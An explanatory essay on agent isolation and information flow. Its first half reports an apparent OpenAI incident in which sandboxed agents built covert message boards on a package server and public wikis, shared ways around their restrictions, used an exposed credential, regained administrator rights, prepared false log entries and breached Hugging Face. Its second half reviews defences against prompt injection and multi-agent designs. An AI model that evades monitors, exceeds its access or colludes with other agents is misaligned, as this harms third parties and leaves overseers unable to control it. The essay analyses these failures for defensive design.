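| Earlier entries in the transcripts | agents tried to change them, but no success found up to 13 July |
| Chain of thought | no evidence of attempts to disguise it |
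| Logs that graders and monitors ultimately see | unaffected by the attempts OpenAI observed |

Keeping a log out of the agent's reach protects the entries already in it. But if software inside the sandbox reports what each command did, an agent that controls that software can still send false reports to the log.

Designers therefore need to know which component produces each entry, as well as who can edit the file. For example, the office agent's payment tool might report paying 1,400 to Northgate. If the planner can interfere with that tool, the monitor should check the bank's own ledger.

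In this incident, the preparations for a false entry remained visible in the transcript, and the agents openly described what they were doing in their reasoning. This is encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring. However, OpenAI was not running such monitoring on these tests, and the agents were mainly concerned with an automated scorer. They might have written less openly if their reasoning had been getting them caught.

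The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

### Agents that could read the web but not write to it

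The wiki case happened earlier but became public only in September. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents had been leaving each other messages on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Reuters says Von Arx and colleagues found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity.

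According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names they chose themselves. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* describes the wiki as 25 years old and largely inactive. The technology site tbreak dates the agents' first attempt to edit the wiki to 11 May and their first success to 24 May.

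The agents were apparently taking a test with timed questions that required web research. They traded answers, shared ways around their restrictions and left instructions for later agents. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* stresses that their task included no instruction to cooperate.

The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and a company spokesperson told Reuters that their activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

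Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents had "(supposedly) controlled access to the Web". A commenter on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* traces the failure of this control to the assumption that requesting a web page can't change it. Websites are supposed to leave a page unchanged when someone requests it, but some don't.

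Agents can pass messages even through a website that works as intended. One example from the comments is a site that publishes a list of the requests it receives, which lets one agent signal to another by choosing what to request. The package server had a similar weakness, because agents could see what others had downloaded.

Another commenter suggests giving agents a stored copy of the web on a server that only returns saved pages. This would close the channel as long as agents can't see each other's requests, but they would lose access to anything published after the copy was made.

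It is less clear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. One commenter thinks that each agent searched for a site it could change, and that their similar training led them to DSEwiki early in the search. DSEwiki would then have been a focal point, like the ones that models chose in Aharon and colleagues' experiments. The commenter says researchers got a similar result with Kimi K2, a model from another company.

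The German wiki was probably one of several such sites. Within a week, Reuters reported traces of the agents on at least 10 more, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, put the number at 12 or more. Volunteers were still finding new sites on 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

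### A habit learned in training

OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. When OpenAI reviewed its past training, it found rare cases in which agents without this tool had found other ways to communicate. Typically, one agent stored a note for itself or tested a shared system, and another agent found what it had written and identified it as coming from another agent. Training then reinforced this way of communicating.

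In one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The model was also in training while the first message board existed. Erasing the board in July did not remove what the model had learned, which may be why a new board appeared so quickly. Schroeder de Witt's warning about conventions learned in training applies here too.

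Agents also passed material to later agents through storage. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights. Deleting stored files between runs would have prevented this.

OpenAI believes the habit grew out of the model's training in collaboration. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require training a similar model without the collaboration tool and comparing the two.

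OpenAI still says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". It distinguishes agents that share a task and use the official tool from agents with separate tasks that find their own channel. The distinction is reasonable for a designer, because a designer can record and limit what passes through an official tool. But the models don't seem to have learned it reliably. If OpenAI is right about the cause, teaching agents to cooperate through the official tool also made them more likely to look for other channels.

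### Causes that nobody has separated

Several conditions coincided in July. Many tasks were impossible, and some agents could work on them for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have, and the sandboxes shared a server. It isn't possible to tell from either report how much each condition contributed, because nobody ran a test that removed one condition and kept the others the same.

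The incident can't show how many attacks cutting off all communication would have prevented. Agents sometimes misbehaved on their own. In May, an agent looking for a missing file used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential. The board probably made the July group attack much larger and faster, but some agents might have tried to break in without it.

In a preliminary test after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production instructions and software could reduce a model's attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold. The same weak isolation might therefore have caused much less trouble with different instructions, although the test was not a rerun of the incident.

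These cases also can't be used to estimate how often isolation fails. They became known because a company noticed an attack and because researchers looked for agents' messages. Sandboxes that kept agents apart would not have made the news, and neither would channels that nobody has found.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes and now requires high-risk programs to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. High-risk work may no longer reach the internet directly or through another system, and can use only a service that supplies cached web pages. Other research may still fetch live pages if OpenAI approves it case by case. That exception leaves some of the risk seen in the wiki case, because a live request reaches somebody else's server.

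OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

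An alert also has to lead somebody to act. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the first message board. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to agents using the server as a message board and decided they didn't need to stop the test. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July didn't realise the board's significance. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

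OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. It is building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It is also expanding the use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Zhong and colleagues' results support the use of these graders, since GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible tasks when it could stop and ask for help. But if the graders relied on the monitors' verdicts, agents could learn to hide their reasoning, as Shah and colleagues warn.

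In July, the agents had no obvious way to ask a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did. One noted that there was no user to tell. Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and a reporting channel alone would not have changed that decision.

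## What is lost when components cannot see each other

When designers close a channel, they also block its legitimate uses. Suppose the office planner no longer reads suppliers' emails and receives only a few fields that another model extracts from them. The restriction can then harm the firm in four ways.

| Cost | Example in the office |
|---|---|
| Failed tasks | the planner pays a quotation because no field shows that it isn't an invoice |
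| Human approvals | Ana has to approve a payment because the amount came from an email |
| Computation and delay | a second model reads every email while the planner waits |
| Engineering effort | someone has to define the fields, write the policy and keep both up to date |

Coding agents that couldn't see their tests and security software that couldn't see inside a VM both lacked facts they needed. Designers can often trade one drawback of restricting what components can see for another. For example, they can let a person approve an action that the policy would otherwise block, or have the planner use more computation to look for a route that needs no approval.

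### Counting approvals

Most benchmarks for restricted agents report only the share of tasks completed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that this leaves out the main benefit of information-flow control. If software can show that an action complies with the policy, the agent doesn't have to ask a person to approve it.

They propose two measures of autonomy. For each run, they count v, the number of tool calls that don't comply with the policy and therefore need a person's approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v over all runs that complete their task. The second measure is the task completion rate with at most k approvals:

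TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (all tasks).

Suppose an agent receives ten invoices and handles eight correctly: five without approval, two with one approval each and one with four. Its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70% and its load is 6. Its completion rate with unlimited approvals, the measure benchmarks usually report for an undefended agent, is 80%.

The load excludes failed tasks, so an agent can reduce it by failing at the tasks that need approval. It is therefore meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

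### Planning around the policy

In Fides, the planner has no access to the security policy. It may open an untrusted variable unnecessarily, and the policy may then block its next action. Kolluri and colleagues modified Fides to create Prudentia, whose planner can see which tools the policy restricts. Before opening a variable, this planner must give a reason and list its planned next actions.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, a careless endorsement does more harm than a careless approval, because if the user overlooks an injected line in the email, the agent may act on it without asking again.

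Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. Basic asks for approval before every consequential action. Basic-IFC works the same way but uses labels to skip unnecessary requests. These are the average results with GPT-5, without attacks:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one | With any number | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
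| Basic-IFC | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Without any approvals, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as Basic did with a person approving everything. But with the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, fewer than the 50.3% for Fides.

The second benchmark, WASP, has agents comment or vote on posts on simulated websites that contain injected instructions. Across four models, Basic was diverted by the attacks in 15% to 61% of runs and needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack on it succeeded. It completed at least as many tasks as Basic with every model. With o4-mini on the simulated Reddit site, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9%, because the planner never saw the text that distracted Basic. WASP is an easy case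 for this design, since the agent doesn't have to read a post's text to comment or vote on it.

Prudentia uses more computation to reduce the number of approvals a person must give. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with o4-mini, the average input was about 800 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with Basic-IFC, 5,400 with Fides and 31,900 with Prudentia. The average number of turns, which roughly tracks delay, rose from 2.6 with Basic-IFC to 7.9 with Prudentia. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 4 to 6 US cents per task, about 4 to 10 times as much as Basic-IFC. If an approval takes half a minute and the person's time costs $30 an hour, each approval costs 25 cents, so saving one approval in every five tasks would cover the cost of the extra computation.

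But approvals also catch mistakes that no attacker caused. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace approvals only as a security measure. If Ana sees fewer payments, she has fewer chances to notice that the planner misread 1,400 as 14,000.

### Teams that each hold part of the facts

A missing fact does the most damage when it would have changed the decision. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with the hidden profile, a method from social psychology. The agents in a team share some facts that favour a wrong answer. Each agent also has a private fact, and the private facts together reveal the right answer. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

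In one task, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to the hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that together count against the tunnel to the town. The right choice is the hill, which can still be reached by road.

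Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, single agents with all the facts answered correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for teams after discussion. Before discussion, the agents' accuracy was between 8% and 22%, depending on the model, which indicates how they would do if they couldn't communicate.

Li and colleagues then changed how the agents shared information in 18 of the tasks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
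|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and an objection to the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but often failed to mention them. Human groups have a similar problem. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of experiments in which groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone knew than facts only one member had. Longer discussions and larger teams didn't solve the problem for the agents. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents, but by less than one point with seven.

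These experiments probably overstate how much splitting information usually hurts performance. Li and colleagues deliberately made the shared facts misleading, and they selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts but rarely with only some. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which requires agents to combine separate pieces of data into one answer, also reports that current models have trouble coordinating as the problem grows.

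For the office agent, the results suggest that the fixed list of answers the email reader can send the planner should include reasons not to pay, such as "quotation", "duplicate" and "disputed". The planner would still miss any problem the designers hadn't listed.

### One agent or several

Even when agents do share what they know, a message usually contains less than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with mutual information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that other agents produce from C. Then

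I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original material does, so an agent that makes perfect use of what it reads can't do better by reading only the messages.

Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five multi-agent designs the same total amount of reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, single agents averaged 41.8% correct and the multi-agent designs 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best multi-agent design nearly matched single agents (42.3% against 42.6%).

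Real models use long or confusing text imperfectly, so separating the components can help. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a sequence of agents did better than a single agent.

The type of task matters too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with similar computing budgets. The table shows average success on four of the six benchmarks.

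| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis improved because several agents could research different questions at once. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before, and the agents used up their budget on coordination. The worst design there, in which the agents couldn't communicate with each other, succeeded only 17.0% of the time. In software repair, every multi-agent design did slightly worse than a single agent.

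Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model when it pays to hand a long task to a fresh agent. Let ε be the probability that an agent makes an error at a given step, and let g = −log(1 − ε). The handoff costs h because the summary omits something. It pays if

Σ (g with the full history − g with a fresh context) > h,

where the sum covers all the steps the fresh agent will carry out. In Anchan and Sen's illustrative example, each step adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, g rises by 0.005 per 1,000 tokens and h is 0.02. A fresh agent that will do only one step is then worth the handoff once the first agent has completed 11 steps. If it will do five steps, the handoff pays after three.

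In a test of the model, agents reconciled a ledger. From measurements of errors and handoff losses, the model predicted that a system split among agents working five steps at a time would start to beat a single agent at about 10 steps. The split system won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. The test didn't cover fewer than 20 steps, where the single agent might have won.

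### The dispute over shared context

Companies that build agents had already argued about this trade-off in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) recommended giving agents each other's full transcripts, because every action involves decisions that a short message leaves out. For example, if two agents build parts of a Flappy Bird clone, one might draw a background that looks like Super Mario while the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the original request wouldn't prevent this, because neither can see what the other has decided.

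The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that sends several others to search for information separately. The system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On another test of web research, token count alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from extra computation, as Tran and Kiela suspect of multi-agent results in general.

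The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks were poorly suited to multiple agents, and Yan accepted helper agents that only answer well-defined questions.

Both have since refined their positions. In January, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) advised developers to start with a single agent. Some teams had spent months on elaborate designs, then found that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. Multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same task. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

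Anthropic still recommends separation when subtasks can run in parallel, when an agent has too many tools, or when a subtask produces a lot of text that the main agent doesn't need. Its *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) adds that material left over from side tasks makes long sessions slower and more expensive.

In April 2026, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was now using several agents successfully, as long as only one of them made changes. Its code reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change proposed by Devin, the coding agent, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand. Yan thinks this is because it has less to read and doesn't inherit the coding agent's assumptions, but gives no figures comparing reviews with and without shared context. The coding agent, which knows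 what the user asked for, then decides which bugs to fix.

A reviewer can therefore do well with little context, but an agent that continues someone else's work usually needs much more. This is another reason to withhold the planner's explanations from the office monitor. But both companies were mainly discussing the quality of the work, not its security.

### Whether to close the edge from email to planner

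To decide whether to hide emails from the planner, the firm has to compare the harm it would prevent with the work it would lose. Let Δp be the fall in the probability of an incident per invoice, D the damage from an incident, Δs the fall in the task success rate, and V the value of completing a task. Considering only these factors, the restriction pays if

Δp × D > Δs × V.

For an agent that works without supervision, Kolluri and colleagues' results give a rough idea of Δs, although AgentDojo's tasks aren't all about invoices. With GPT-5, an unrestricted agent completed 72.3% of tasks when a person approved everything, so it would presumably complete about as many if nobody had to approve anything. Fides completed 57.1% without approvals, a loss of 15.2 percentage points. Prudentia's loss was 29.7 points with GPT-4o and 3.4 points with o3-mini, and it had no loss with GPT-5.

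The other values here are assumptions. If the agent fails, Ana processes the invoice herself, which costs 5. One invoice in 2,000 contains an attack, and 20% of attacks succeed against the unrestricted planner but none against the restricted one. Each successful attack costs 5,000, the limit on a single payment. The restriction then prevents an average loss of

(0.2 / 2,000) × 5,000 = 0.50 per invoice,

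but costs 0.152 × 5 = 0.76 in lost work, so it doesn't pay. Fairly small changes to these values can reverse the decision.

| Change to the starting values | Loss prevented per invoice | Work lost per invoice | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.76 | no |
| One invoice in 500 contains an attack | 2.00 | 0.76 | yes |
| An incident costs 20,000 | 2.00 | 0.76 | yes |
| A failed task costs Ana only 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | yes |
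| Task success falls by only 3.4 points | 0.50 | 0.17 | yes |
| Task success falls by 3.4 points, but only 1% of attacks would have succeeded | 0.025 | 0.17 | no |

The firm must also add the other three costs to the right-hand side. A few cents of computation would rarely change the result, but engineering could. If the design takes 20,000 worth of engineers' time and the firm handles 100 invoices a month, engineering adds about 5.60 per invoice when spread over three years, far more than the restriction saves in any row of the table. A software company that spreads the same work over millions of invoices can almost ignore this cost.

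How much of a burden approvals are depends on what the firm would do otherwise. If Ana currently approves every payment, a design like Prudentia would save her time. Prudentia also completed more tasks than Basic with GPT-5, so such a design could be worthwhile even if it prevented no attacks. The firm would then have to consider the ordinary mistakes that Ana would no longer catch.

The firm can estimate a task's value and the cost of computation from its own records, and measure the fall in task success by running both designs on old invoices. Damage is harder to estimate. The bank's limit caps the loss from a single payment, but there is no similar limit on the harm from a leaked payroll file.

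Nobody can yet measure well how much the restriction lowers the probability of an incident. That depends on how often attackers will try and how well they adapt to it, and benchmarks with fixed attacks measure neither. If the main danger is a planner with an unintended goal, hiding emails may barely change the probability.

The firm can't settle the question quickly from its own experience either. With the starting values, the restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more than one incident per 6,600 invoices or so. After n invoices without an incident, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A year without incidents, or 1,200 invoices, therefore rules out only rates above one in 400. Showing that the unrestricted planner is safe enough would take almost 20,000 invoices without an incident, or more than 16 years.
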